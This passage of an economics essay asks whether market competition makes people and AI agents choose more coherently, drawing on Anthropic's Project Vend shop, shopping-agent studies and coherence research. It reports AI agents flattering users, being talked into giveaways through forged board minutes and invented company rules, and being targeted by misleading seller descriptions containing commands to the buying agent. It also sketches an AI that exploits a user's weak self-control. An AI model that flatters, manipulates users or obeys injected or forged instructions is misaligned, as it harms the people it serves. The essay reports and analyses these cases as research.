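These models mostly compare traders who are already consistent, in that each maximises expected utility. The traders differ in their beliefs, patience and attitudes to risk. The models therefore can't show that a consistent trader would drive out an inconsistent one. Where the hypothesis holds, wealth moves to traders who predict accurately and save a lot.

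Markets don't necessarily drive out people who choose inconsistently. Selden and Wei showed that a present-biased person with logarithmic utility buys exactly what some consistent person would buy. If the two have the same beliefs and income, wealth selection will affect them equally. A present-biased person who saves little will fall behind, but so will a consistent person who prefers to spend now.

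Some consistent people do badly. Someone who cares only about average wealth would put all their money into the risky investment in the table and would typically lose almost all of it, despite having coherent preferences and correct beliefs. Blume and Easley note that an investor who follows a rational rule can lose to one who follows a rule no rational investor would use, even when both save equally.

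People who depart from expected utility in other ways can survive. Blume and Easley describe a model by Scott Condie of people who prefer known odds to unknown ones. If the economy as a whole has no risk, these people can hold safe portfolios and survive alongside expected-utility maximisers with accurate beliefs. If the economy does have risk, they generally either vanish or have no lasting effect on prices.

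Even among firms, which can go bankrupt, selection may not favour those that maximise profits. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner studied firms with uncertain earnings. A firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends keeps only limited reserves, so a run of losses will almost certainly bankrupt it eventually. Firms that pay out less have a chance of lasting indefinitely.

### Consistency and wealth in real households

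There is some evidence that more consistent households are richer. For *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) ran a large experiment with members of a Dutch research panel. Each person made 25 choices involving risk, splitting tokens between two accounts at a different exchange rate each time. A person is inconsistent if, for example, they choose split A when split B is cheaper, and later choose B when A is cheaper.

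Choi and colleagues found that an increase of one standard deviation in consistency was associated with 15 to 19 percent more household wealth. The association remained after they accounted for current income, education and family structure, and changed little when they added past income, risk tolerance and personality.

This doesn't show that inconsistency made people poorer. Choi and colleagues interpret the score as a measure of general decision-making ability, which could also help someone choose a mortgage or plan for retirement. Wealth might also help people choose consistently, perhaps by giving them more practice with financial decisions. A gap of this size is far too small to drive anyone out of the market.

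In an earlier version of their research, Choi and colleagues reported that younger people were more consistent than older ones. If a lifetime of losses made people consistent, we would expect older people to be more consistent. But ageing and differences in schooling between generations could hide such an effect, so the finding is only weak evidence against it.

*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) estimated how much money someone could extract from real shoppers. Suppose coffee costs $2 and tea $1 one week, and the prices swap the next week. A shopper buys four coffees and one tea in the first week, then one coffee and four teas in the second. Each basket costs $9, but in both weeks the other basket would have cost $6. The first week's choice implies that the shopper prefers the coffee basket, and the second week's implies the reverse.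 Buying the same baskets in the opposite order would have saved $6, the amount a dealer could in principle extract.

Echenique and colleagues found many such contradictions in records of food purchases in the American Midwest from 1991 to 1993, but most were worth little money. They could not reject the hypothesis that the shoppers were rational and that errors in the data produced the contradictions. Some households may also have stocked up one week and bought less the next, which would look inconsistent even if they planned it.

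The measure shows how much money a dealer could extract from shoppers by exploiting their inconsistent choices, not how much they lost at a supermarket's posted prices. It also misses mistakes such as paying for a forgotten subscription. But if a dealer could extract so little from most people, such losses put hardly any pressure on them to become consistent.

### Why the losers remain

After 34 tosses of the biased coin, the trader who thinks it is fair typically has a third of the total wealth instead of half. This shift in wealth has made the price more accurate, but both traders are still in the market and neither has changed their beliefs.

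Blume and Easley warn that the comparison with biological evolution fails because markets have no clear equivalent of genetic inheritance. A rich investor has more influence on prices but doesn't produce more people who think the same way. Death also interrupts market selection. Garleanu and Panageas describe an economy in which people live for a limited time and all newborns start with the same resources, whatever their preferences. Some types accumulate wealth faster than others, but no type ever dominates.

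Selection would change the population if somebody replaced the losers with copies of the winners. Suppose 100 traders bet on the coin, half with each belief, and an owner later replaces them with 100 copies, allotted in proportion to each trader's wealth. If the owner does this after 34 tosses, about 67 of the 100 will typically have the accurate belief, compared with about 97 after 172 tosses.

Copying the richest traders drives out those who choose badly only if the losers have no outside income that keeps them in the market and the copies keep the beliefs and habits that made the originals rich. There must also be enough bets for skill to outweigh luck. This process selects for consistency in particular only if inconsistency itself causes the losses. If consistent and inconsistent traders bet and saved alike, copying the richest would typically leave the proportion of inconsistent traders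 unchanged. Human households meet few of these conditions, though developers can easily copy AI models.

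## Whether AI agents are exploited in markets and then corrected

An AI agent here is a language model that can take actions, such as placing an order. Since 2025, several groups have let AI agents buy or sell things, with real money or in simulated markets. Many of these agents lost money or chose badly, but often for reasons other than conflicting preferences.

### A shop in Anthropic's office

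In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, which they nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. According to the instructions Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, the agent was to generate profits and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

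The shop lost money. Anthropic reports that employees talked Claudius into giving them discount codes, and that it gave some items away. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted them too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's steepest loss came when Claudius bought a lot of cubes and priced them below what it had paid. It also passed up a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online.

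Claudius sold cubes below cost, apparently because it hadn't looked up what they cost. Its discounts may have a different cause, as Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. An agent that puts its customers' wishes ahead of the shop's profits will keep losing money, but its choices could still be consistent with one another.

The clearest case of incoherence was a 25 percent discount for Anthropic employees, who made up about 99 percent of the customers. When an employee questioned the discount, Claudius agreed. After more discussion, it announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

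Claudius acted like a gym member who plans to exercise and then stays at home, but it may simply have lost track of the plan. It couldn't process the shop's whole history at once, so it relied on notes, and Anthropic lists memory among its main problems. People who are slow to cancel a subscription may likewise have forgotten about it. Either way, Claudius could describe its mistake and propose a remedy, but it didn't change its own behavior, which Grace's first route would require.

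### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Anthropic and Andon Labs gave it customer records, better web search and a stock list that always showed what it had paid for each item. They also made it research prices and delivery times before answering a request. By the end of the phase, Claudius rarely had a losing week.

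It's hard to say how much the better model contributed, because other things changed at about the same time. Anthropic counts the required research among the most effective changes. Employees had also begun to tire of asking for discounts, which would have helped the old Claudius too.

Supervision by another agent worked less well. Anthropic added a chief executive, Seymour Cash, to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. One extra refund cancels the saving from refusing four 25 percent discounts on items of the same price. Cash also approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it denied. It ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic thinks it shared many of the same blind spots.

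Employees also found new ways to fool the agents. One convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, and Claudius then announced that a member of staff had been elected to the job. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance until somebody told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. The shop's history roughly fits Omohundro's claim that outside pressure corrects only the weaknesses that somebody is currently exploiting.

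### Harder customers

In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal let Claudius run a vending machine in its newsroom. Joanna Stern, the journalist who stocked it, wrote an account that To Vima republished. The first version still used Sonnet 3.7. After more than 140 messages, a reporter persuaded it to act as a Soviet vending machine and give everything away, supposedly for one day. When another reporter cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, it complied. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, which it gave away. By then it had lost more than $1,000.

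After a week, Anthropic brought in the version with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. It refused price cuts for a while. Then the first reporter produced forged minutes in which a board suspended Cash's powers and all for-profit sales. Both agents eventually accepted the minutes, and everything was free again.

The newsroom is a better comparison than Anthropic's office because the shop and many of the customers stayed the same when the agents changed. The new version held out longer but failed in much the same way. Anthropic and Andon Labs thought the growing number of messages might have made it lose track of its goals. They also said the model had fewer safeguards than the Claude models Anthropic sells. The agent failed mostly because it was gullible, since an agent working for that board would have been right to obey the minutes if they had been real.

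There is less information about 2026 models. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test in which about 25 Fortune journalists tried to break another Andon Labs agent. It rejected a forged letter that named senior staff. But when dozens of requests arrived together, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made, then ordered everything the night before the event. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said the original office machine now runs so well that he doubts people could do much better, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

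Andon Labs has also opened a San Francisco shop run by an agent called Luna. *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (SFist, 2026) reports that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and forgot to schedule any staff for opening day. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna later dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but had forgotten its own policy and needed a reminder. As with the discount codes, the agent made a rule and then didn't follow it, and forgetting seems the more likely explanation here.

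By September 2026, the AI agent Luna had $60,000 left of its original $100,000, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The article also said the shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the lease costs $7,500 a month, so if rent comes out of the same money, five months' rent would explain most of the $40,000 drop. Observer also reports that the founders opened the shop to find out where Luna fails and to improve tests of AI, not to make a profit. Losses therefore put less pressure on them to fix Luna than they would put on owners who wanted a profit.

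### Choosing from a page of eight products

A shop's losses show up in its accounts, but a user may not notice as easily when an agent buys the wrong thing for them. Companies have already begun to sell services that let agents shop for users. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI announced a way to buy products inside ChatGPT.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shopping site to see what such agents choose. Each page showed eight products of one kind, such as staplers or washing machines, in two rows of four. The agent had to pick one that would suit a typical person. For each of eight kinds of product, the researchers generated 500 pages, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels such as "Sponsored".

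All three main models favoured the top row, but they favoured different columns. The table, calculated from the study's estimates, shows how often each model would choose each position if the eight products were otherwise identical. If position made no difference, each product would be chosen 12.5 percent of the time.

| Model | Top row, first | Top row, second | Top row, third | Top row, fourth | Whole bottom row |
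|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% | 41% |

An agent that buys a different stapler because the website reordered the products is incoherent, unless its user cares where products appear on the page. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Position still affected their choices when they received a plain list of product data, so the effect didn't come from misreading the page.

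In another test, all the products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper. When the discount was 1 percent, GPT-4o missed it 25 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 3.5 more than 63 percent. Newer models did better, though GPT-4.1 missed some small discounts about 9 percent of the time. On a $100 product, missing a 1 percent discount 63 percent of the time costs the user an average of 63 cents, which hardly anyone would notice. But if agents miss small discounts, a seller that cuts its price slightly may gain few customers. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's models, buyers who respond less to price cuts let firms charge more.

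Sellers can also adapt to the agents. Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite a product's description using competitors' sales data. A single revision significantly raised the product's share of purchases in a quarter of the experiments. The average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on which model was buying. With eight products, the average share is 12.5 percent, so the larger gain would raise a typical product's sales by almost half. But some of the new descriptions may have given the agents useful information, so gullibility may not explain the whole gain.

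Updates to the models didn't always remove their biases. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final release, the model went from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top. A seller who had placed a product to suit the old version would have had to find a new position, but the user's agent was still influenced by position. These results are from models released in 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

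### A market of AI buyers and sellers

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built mainly by Microsoft researchers, with AI agents on both sides. Some agents act for customers who want, for example, a particular Mexican dish at a restaurant with live music, and others answer questions and make offers for the restaurants.

Bansal and colleagues value a suitable meal at twice its average price, so a meal that costs $11 on average is worth $22. An agent that buys it for $10 at a suitable restaurant gains its customer $12. If the customer wanted live music and the restaurant has none, the meal counts as worthless and the customer loses $10.

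When the agents received only the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for their customers. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the search returned more options. In a market with 100 customers and 300 restaurants, Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from three to 100. The customers' total gains fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

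A buyer that could compare every option without effort would never do worse with more options, because it could ignore the extra ones. Most of these agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the longer lists led some agents to contact less suitable restaurants, whose offers then arrived first.

All the models tended to accept the first offer. By the study's estimate, this gave faster offers a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better ones. In Laibson's three-day example, competition protects the naive consumer because dealers undercut each other, but this works only if the consumer compares prices. If an agent takes the first offer, a restaurant has more reason to respond quickly than to lower its price.

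Bansal and colleagues also tested misleading business descriptions that contained invented awards, made-up popularity, frightening claims about competitors or commands addressed to the customer's agent. Berkowitz, in a summary of the study, reports that only a few models, such as Sonnet 4, consistently resisted all of these. Sonnet 4's results still fell by 65 percent when it had more options, so an agent can be hard to deceive and still choose badly. The agents in this market exchanged messages instead of clicking through web pages, so the results don't show how they would handle a design like Amazon's cancellation process.

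One small model, Qwen3-14b, came closer to conflicting with itself. In some of the trials that Bansal and colleagues examined by hand, it generated criticism of its own wrong actions while carrying them out. It also made too many purchases, with no clear basis for its choices. But it was generally poor at the task, so this may reflect limited ability rather than two competing preferences.

### Coherence in the laboratory

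Economists can also test an AI agent for incoherence without running a market, much as Choi and colleagues tested their Dutch participants.

Language models have often done well in tests of economic rationality. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, cite five studies from 2023 to 2025 in which models behaved consistently with maximising expected utility, including in choices that involved risk and delay. But they doubt that this settles the matter, and they cite another study that gives reason to question whether models have stable preferences at all. In a 2024 test of economic reasoning in strategic settings, the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored only 33 percent better than guessing.

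In *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) report that models' strategic decisions depend to varying degrees on the context and wording of the question. Much of the research they survey used GPT-4-generation models, which are now old.

A model can pass a test of coherence and still be sensitive to wording. Suppose it values a mug at $6 when the mug is described as a gift and at $5 when it is described as office equipment. If the test uses only one description, the model's answers may all be consistent. But a dealer who switched descriptions could buy the mug from the model for $5 and sell it back for $6.

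Hadfield and Koh point out that the models have also learned from economics textbooks. A model may therefore give textbook answers when a question looks like an economics exercise, but still take the first offer when it is shopping. Loomes and colleagues had a similar worry about people in laboratory money pumps.

### Who pays for the mistake and who can fix it

In the shops, the organisations that ran the agents could see what was going wrong and act on it. A person who uses a shopping agent is less able to do either.

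| Agent | Who loses money | Who can see the loss | Who can change the agent | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudius in the office | The organisers | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Both, and Anthropic also makes the model | They improved its tools, procedures and model over several months |
| Claudius in the newsroom | Mainly the organisers | The organisers and the journalists | Anthropic and Andon Labs | They changed the model and added a supervisor after a week, but it failed again |
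| Luna | Andon Labs | Andon Labs and visitors, since screens in the shop show its sales | Andon Labs, though Anthropic makes the model | Humans still approve its decisions, and it was losing money after five months |
| A shopping agent | Its user | Whoever compares the purchase with the alternatives | Mainly its developer | Newer models miss fewer bargains, but position still affects their choices |

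The two studies of shopping agents used no real customers' money, so they show what users could lose but not how quickly a developer would respond to complaints. Few users would know to complain, because they see what the agent bought but not the better offer it missed. A developer can find such mistakes by testing the agent, as Allouah and colleagues did. Sellers also have a reason to look for these mistakes, but they would profit by keeping them secret.

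Copies of the same model may also make the same mistake. Hadfield and Koh note that agents' errors needn't distort prices if the errors are independent and average out to zero, and if each buyer is small. A description that exploits a weakness in one copy may work on every other copy, so a seller can earn far more from it than from exploiting one person's odd habit. But a developer could correct all the copies at once, as with Assistant-Bot.

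A company can also limit the damage without making the agent more coherent. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) describes a check for agents that buy without asking. A second, cheaper model reads only the shopper's stated concern and the product information, and decides whether they justify a purchase. If they don't, the agent can at most ask the user to confirm. Like the procedures Anthropic imposed on Claudius, this check could prevent a bad purchase without changing the model that proposed it.

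### Agents that protect people from themselves

An AI agent that makes few mistakes itself could also save its user from paying for the user's own mistakes. In Einav and colleagues' inattention model, a typical forgetful subscriber wastes $46. An agent that checked every subscription each month and cancelled the unwanted ones could save almost all of that, without making the subscriber any more attentive.

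Present bias would be harder for an agent to help with. The agent could cancel a gym membership after a month without visits, but a naive member who expects to start going next week might tell it not to. A sophisticated member could tell the agent in advance to ignore any later instruction to keep the membership, making the agent a commitment device.

People who use agents may also learn less from their mistakes. The credit-card customers in Agarwal and colleagues' study gradually forgot what they had learned from paying a fee. A customer whose agent pays every bill on time has no late fees to remind them, and might pay more fees than before if they stopped using the agent.

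Other customers could end up paying more. In the earlier example of competing banks, suppose agents help most of the naive customers avoid the overdraft fee, and the share of customers who pay it falls from half to one in ten. Each customer who gains an agent saves $30, but everyone else pays $20 more.

Agents could also bargain for lower prices. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ichihashi and Smolin in which an AI biases its recommendations to push down a monopolist's price. Suppose a monopoly bank offers an account that costs $50 to provide and is worth $100 to customers. It would normally charge $100. If every customer followed an agent that rejected any account above $60, the bank would earn more by charging $60 than by selling nothing. The agent would have to turn down an $80 account even though buying it would leave the customer $20 better off. A person might accept the $80 offer,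 but a developer could make the agent stick to its rule, like the resolute chooser who avoids the money pump by keeping to a plan.

All of this assumes that the agent works for its user. If its developer took commissions from sellers, the developer would have the same reason to steer users toward expensive products as the financial advisers in Inderst and Ottaviani's model. Users who left price checking to the agent would be unlikely to notice.

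## What competition among AI developers selects for

When a shopping agent makes a bad purchase, its user loses the money, but only its developer can retrain it. Grace expected agents to reform themselves, but also thought losses could make them more coherent through their makers or through competition between more and less coherent agents. For commercial AI, the last two routes depend on what developers gain by improving a model and what their customers pay for.

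### A consumer and an AI model

| | Consumer | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the loss | The consumer | Usually the user, or the business that runs the agent. The developer loses only if customers complain or leave |
| Who can change the agent | The consumer, with difficulty | The developer, by retraining it. Businesses can also change its instructions and tools |
| How many cases feed each correction | One person's experience | Up to millions of users' tasks, plus the developer's tests |
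| Whether successful versions spread by copying | Barely, since people copy habits but not whole characters | Yes, because every user of a new version gets the same model |
| Whether the party able to correct a mistake gains by doing so | Usually | Only if the mistake costs the developer more than it earns |

Developers can change a model at almost every stage of its training. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* credits that model's better behaviour to changes ranging from the data in its early training to the grading in its reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score.

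Developers can also learn from mistakes that are too rare for any one user to notice. Suppose an agent renews an unwanted subscription in one of every 10,000 tasks. Someone who gives it 100 tasks a year would see this about once a century. A developer whose model handles a million tasks a day would have 100 examples a day, provided somebody recognises them as mistakes.

Copying a model spreads a correction quickly, but it also spreads everything else about the model. Suppose one version finishes 90 percent of its tasks and isn't swayed by misleading product descriptions, while another finishes 92 percent but is swayed by them. If buyers compare only completion rates, the developer will release the second version to everybody.

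Hadfield and Koh describe an extreme case, a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some machines copy themselves unusually fast, and buyers can't reliably tell them from the rest. In every stable outcome, the fast copiers take over and people consume nothing. The present market is very different, because developers choose which models to copy. But the model shows that selection favours whatever gets copied, which may not serve the buyer.

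### Buyers who want long jobs finished

The best reason to expect selection for coherence is that businesses pay for work with many steps, such as building a financial model from a folder of reports. If an agent has a 99 percent chance of getting each step right and can't fix its mistakes, it will complete 100 steps correctly about 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, that rises to about 90 percent. A developer that prevents nine in ten errors therefore has a far more useful product to sell.

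A commenter on Sohl-Dickstein's post about the hot mess theory argued that less coherent AIs would struggle to take over the world, but would also struggle to compete in the marketplace and possibly even in training. The commenter was nevertheless planning for AIs that are about as much of a mess as people are.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which first ran Anthropic's office shop, and at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable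 with its current tasks.

A business may need more than an even chance of success. If a model is equally likely to fail at every moment of a task, a 320-minute horizon at 50 percent success implies a horizon of about 103 minutes at 80 percent. The figures also don't show why models improved, since longer horizons may come from greater knowledge or better error-checking as well as from steps that fit together.

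Some developers now advertise consistency. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra correctly answered 62.5 percent of the questions on a spreadsheet analysis test in all five attempts. If every question were equally hard, this would require a success rate of about 91 percent per attempt. A developer can raise such a score by making the model more accurate or less likely to get a question right one time and wrong the next.

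Developers also compete on price. OpenAI said the same model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a test of professional work, at about 5 percent of the estimated cost per task. OpenAI made the comparison itself, and Fable's score left out nine of the 122 tasks. But if differences in cost are anywhere near that large, a business whose staff check the work anyway might prefer a cheaper model that makes more mistakes.

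### Keeping to a task and keeping a goal

An agent that books a hotel for the nights its customer will be in the city is coherent within that task. It would have a stable goal across situations if it also tried, for example, to save money or obtain more computing power, no matter who it was working for or what they had asked. Grace's claim about goal-directed AI is about goals that persist across tasks in this way.

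An AI agent can give customers what they pay for without having preferences of its own. A travel agent that finds the cheapest flight for one customer and the most comfortable for the next is doing its job well. Competition for bookings would penalise an agent for mixing up the dates, but not for lacking its own preferences about flights.

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI could develop as a large collection of services, each performing a bounded task. On this view, an economy could automate most kinds of work without building any agent that pursues its own long-term goals. So far, the leading developers have mostly trained general models and then adapted them. OpenAI, for example, sells a version of GPT-6.2 Astra configured for lawyers, according to IBTimes UK. Such models could still provide the services Drexler described if each copy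 does a limited job and then stops.

The distinction becomes less clear as jobs get longer. An agent that runs a shop for a year has to pursue the owner's aims across many different situations. It would then be goal-directed for as long as the job lasted, though somebody else could change the goal.

### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

If competition were already making AI more coherent, one might expect more capable models to behave more consistently. Hägele and colleagues gave models the same questions at least 30 times each and divided their errors into two parts. Bias is the error that remains in the average answer, and variance is how much the answers scatter around that average:

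error = bias² + variance.

They define error-incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance. For example, suppose the correct price for an item is $10, and four models set these prices over many attempts.

| Prices the model sets | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always $12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| $8 or $12, equally often | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| $11 or $15, equally often | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
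| $10 or $12, equally often | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

A shopkeeper would choose the model that sets $10 or $12 over the one that sets $11 or $15, because it has less bias and less variance. Its error-incoherence is still higher, because bias makes up a smaller share of its error.

The experiments mainly tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In every setting, variance accounted for a larger share of the models' errors on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be because harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median had markedly higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, but similar accuracy.

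As the Qwen3 models got larger, their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models on an artificial task, imitating a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models reduced their bias much faster than their variance, as if they learned the right goal before they learned to pursue it consistently.

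In a test with o4-mini, averaging several attempts reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts but did not change bias. A business could therefore get more consistent answers by paying for four attempts instead of one. It can't do this when the agent's actions are hard to undo, such as sending a customer a refund.

Critics have mostly attacked Hägele and colleagues' conclusions about dangerous AI. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* describes a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error comes from variance, but it could still pursue goals its users oppose. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, replied that such a model would put people in a much better position. He also expects measurements of how errors change with scale to predict the behaviour of very advanced AI better than thought experiments do. *Another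 short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle whether the conclusion is right. A member of the research team agreed, in the discussion of the first critique, that some of the writing overstated what the results imply, especially for superintelligence.

As evidence about what competition selects for, the measure is limited mainly because it compares repeated attempts at one task and doesn't test whether a model has the same goals in different tasks. Even within a task, a model's answers may vary because it lacks the knowledge to answer correctly, as a person's would when guessing in a quiz. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear correct answers, and expect bias to dominate where developers train models towards a badly specified goal.

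### Preferences on a single scale

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) looked for something closer to lasting goals. They asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, then tried to assign each outcome a utility that would predict the choices.

Suppose a model chooses A over B, and B over C, in 84 percent of trials each. If its judgements vary along a bell curve, each figure implies a gap of about one standard deviation between the two utilities. A should then be about two standard deviations above C, and the model should choose A over C about 98 percent of the time. If it does, the three outcomes fit on one scale. If it chooses C half the time, they don't, and if it usually chooses C, its preferences are circular, like those in a money pump.

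Mazeika and colleagues reported that larger models' choices better fitted a scale ranking outcomes. This finding and the hot mess results could both be true, because a model could rank outcomes in an orderly way and still give scattered answers to a hard science question.

Hadfield and Koh's doubts about whether models have stable preferences apply here too. A model may also fail to act on the priorities it states, as Claudius did with its discounts, so its answers to a questionnaire can make it look more consistent than it is. Even if larger models do have more orderly preferences, the result doesn't show that competition caused this, because developers didn't choose which models to release by testing whether their preferences fitted a scale.

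### Twenty-five models in 38 games

Games can be used to study what models choose when their choices affect their score. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games from experimental economics. In one of the games on strategic depth, players try to guess a fraction of the average guess, so each has to work out what the others will do.

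| Measure | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Strategic depth | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Competitiveness | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Cooperation | 1.5% | 71.5% |

The cooperation games include the prisoner's dilemma. In the version Affonso illustrates, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. They know from the start that they will play ten rounds. GPT-5 Nano cooperated least and Claude Opus 4.6 most.

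That comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the two models had different opponents. GPT-5 Nano was among 16 models that played each other, while Opus 4.6 was among nine that played only fixed strategies. A player that starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move cooperates in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates, but in only one with a partner that always defects. Still, after a partner had cooperated, Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time and GPT-5 Nano only 2 percent, so the difference in opponents can't explain most of the gap.

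Affonso attributes the similar scores for coordination and strategy to the logic and mathematics in the text that all developers use for training, and the differences in cooperation to each developer's later training. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it. Competition could also have made the models similar if developers dropped versions that reasoned badly. Affonso tested only released models. Testing models before their later training, or comparing released versions with rejected ones, could help separate the explanations. If the rejected versions scored about as well on coordination, selection by developers could hardly explain the similarity.

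A single market pressure does not easily explain the changes in cooperation. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent. If customers strongly rewarded either cooperation or its absence, both companies' models would probably have changed in the same direction. Their customers may want different things, but more likely few of them have measured how cooperative the models are.

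A cooperation score is weak evidence of coherence, because a player can be coherent whether it always cooperates or always defects. A player who cares only about its own points should defect in the last round, when its partner can no longer retaliate. If a player instead values its partner's points at a fraction *w* of its own, and the partner cooperates in the last round, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*w* and defecting is worth 5. The player should then cooperate when *w* is above 2/3. Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57 percent of last rounds, as such a player sometimes would. But a player this generous should also cooperate with a partner it expects to defect, because 5*w* is then more than 1 + *w*, and Opus 4.6 rarely cooperated after a defection. Its choices fit better with a wish to return favours, which can be as coherent as selfishness.

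Llama 3.3 70B cooperated less often after its partner cooperated (14 percent of the time) than after its partner defected (22 percent), so a partner could profit by defecting. An inconsistency like that would cost its user money in a real negotiation.

A better test of coherence would present the same game in different settings, such as a price negotiation and a shared fishery, and see whether a model's choices changed. Affonso planned tests with different cover stories and goals but did not run them at scale. The nine models that faced fixed strategies played each combination only once. The paper's trial counts also conflict, with 54,560 for one part of the study but only 51,906 in total.

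### Obedience, company and attention

Some buyers may want an agent that gives up a task easily when told to. An employer who tells an agent to stop work on a project usually wants it to stop, even if it has nearly finished. An agent with a strong goal of its own would be worse in this respect, however consistent its plans were.

Other buyers may want a stubborn agent. Hadfield and Koh point out that a person often does best to send a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal, and that an owner can choose an AI negotiator's preferences much more freely than a human one's. Suppose two businesses have $100 to divide. An agent that refuses any share below $70 will get $70 from a flexible opponent. If both businesses buy such agents, they will never agree and will get nothing. Hadfield and Koh call this danger a race to the bottom. Both agents would be entirely coherent, but competition between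 their buyers would have selected for the stubbornness that prevented a deal.

People who use an AI for company may prefer one that agrees with them. Suppose two friends ask the same model whether to accept similar jobs, and it encourages the one who sounds keen and warns off the one who sounds doubtful. Its advice is inconsistent as a judgment of the jobs, but if its training rewarded approval, it is consistent in seeking approval. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering, and said that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal. Customers' immediate reactions can thus select for agreeableness, though a developer may reverse the change once enough people object.

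Whether a developer gains from holding users' attention depends on how it charges. Suppose each message costs one cent to generate, and a model could settle a user's question in one message or stretch the conversation to five. A developer that earns two cents a message from advertising makes a profit of one cent from the short conversation and five from the long one. A developer that charges a flat $20 a month saves four cents by keeping the conversation short, and profits most from subscribers who never log in. But it may still want subscribers to chat often enough that they don't cancel.

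A product that profits from attention could combine a coherent AI with inconsistent users. Someone might plan to stop talking to a companion app at eleven every night but regularly stay until one. An AI that remembered what had kept this person talking, and planned its conversations accordingly, would earn the developer more than a forgetful one. Competition would then reward coherence in the AI because it helps defeat the user's plan. The developer could correct the problem but would lose revenue, like the firms with price floors in Heidhues and Kőszegi's models.

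### The model OpenAI held back

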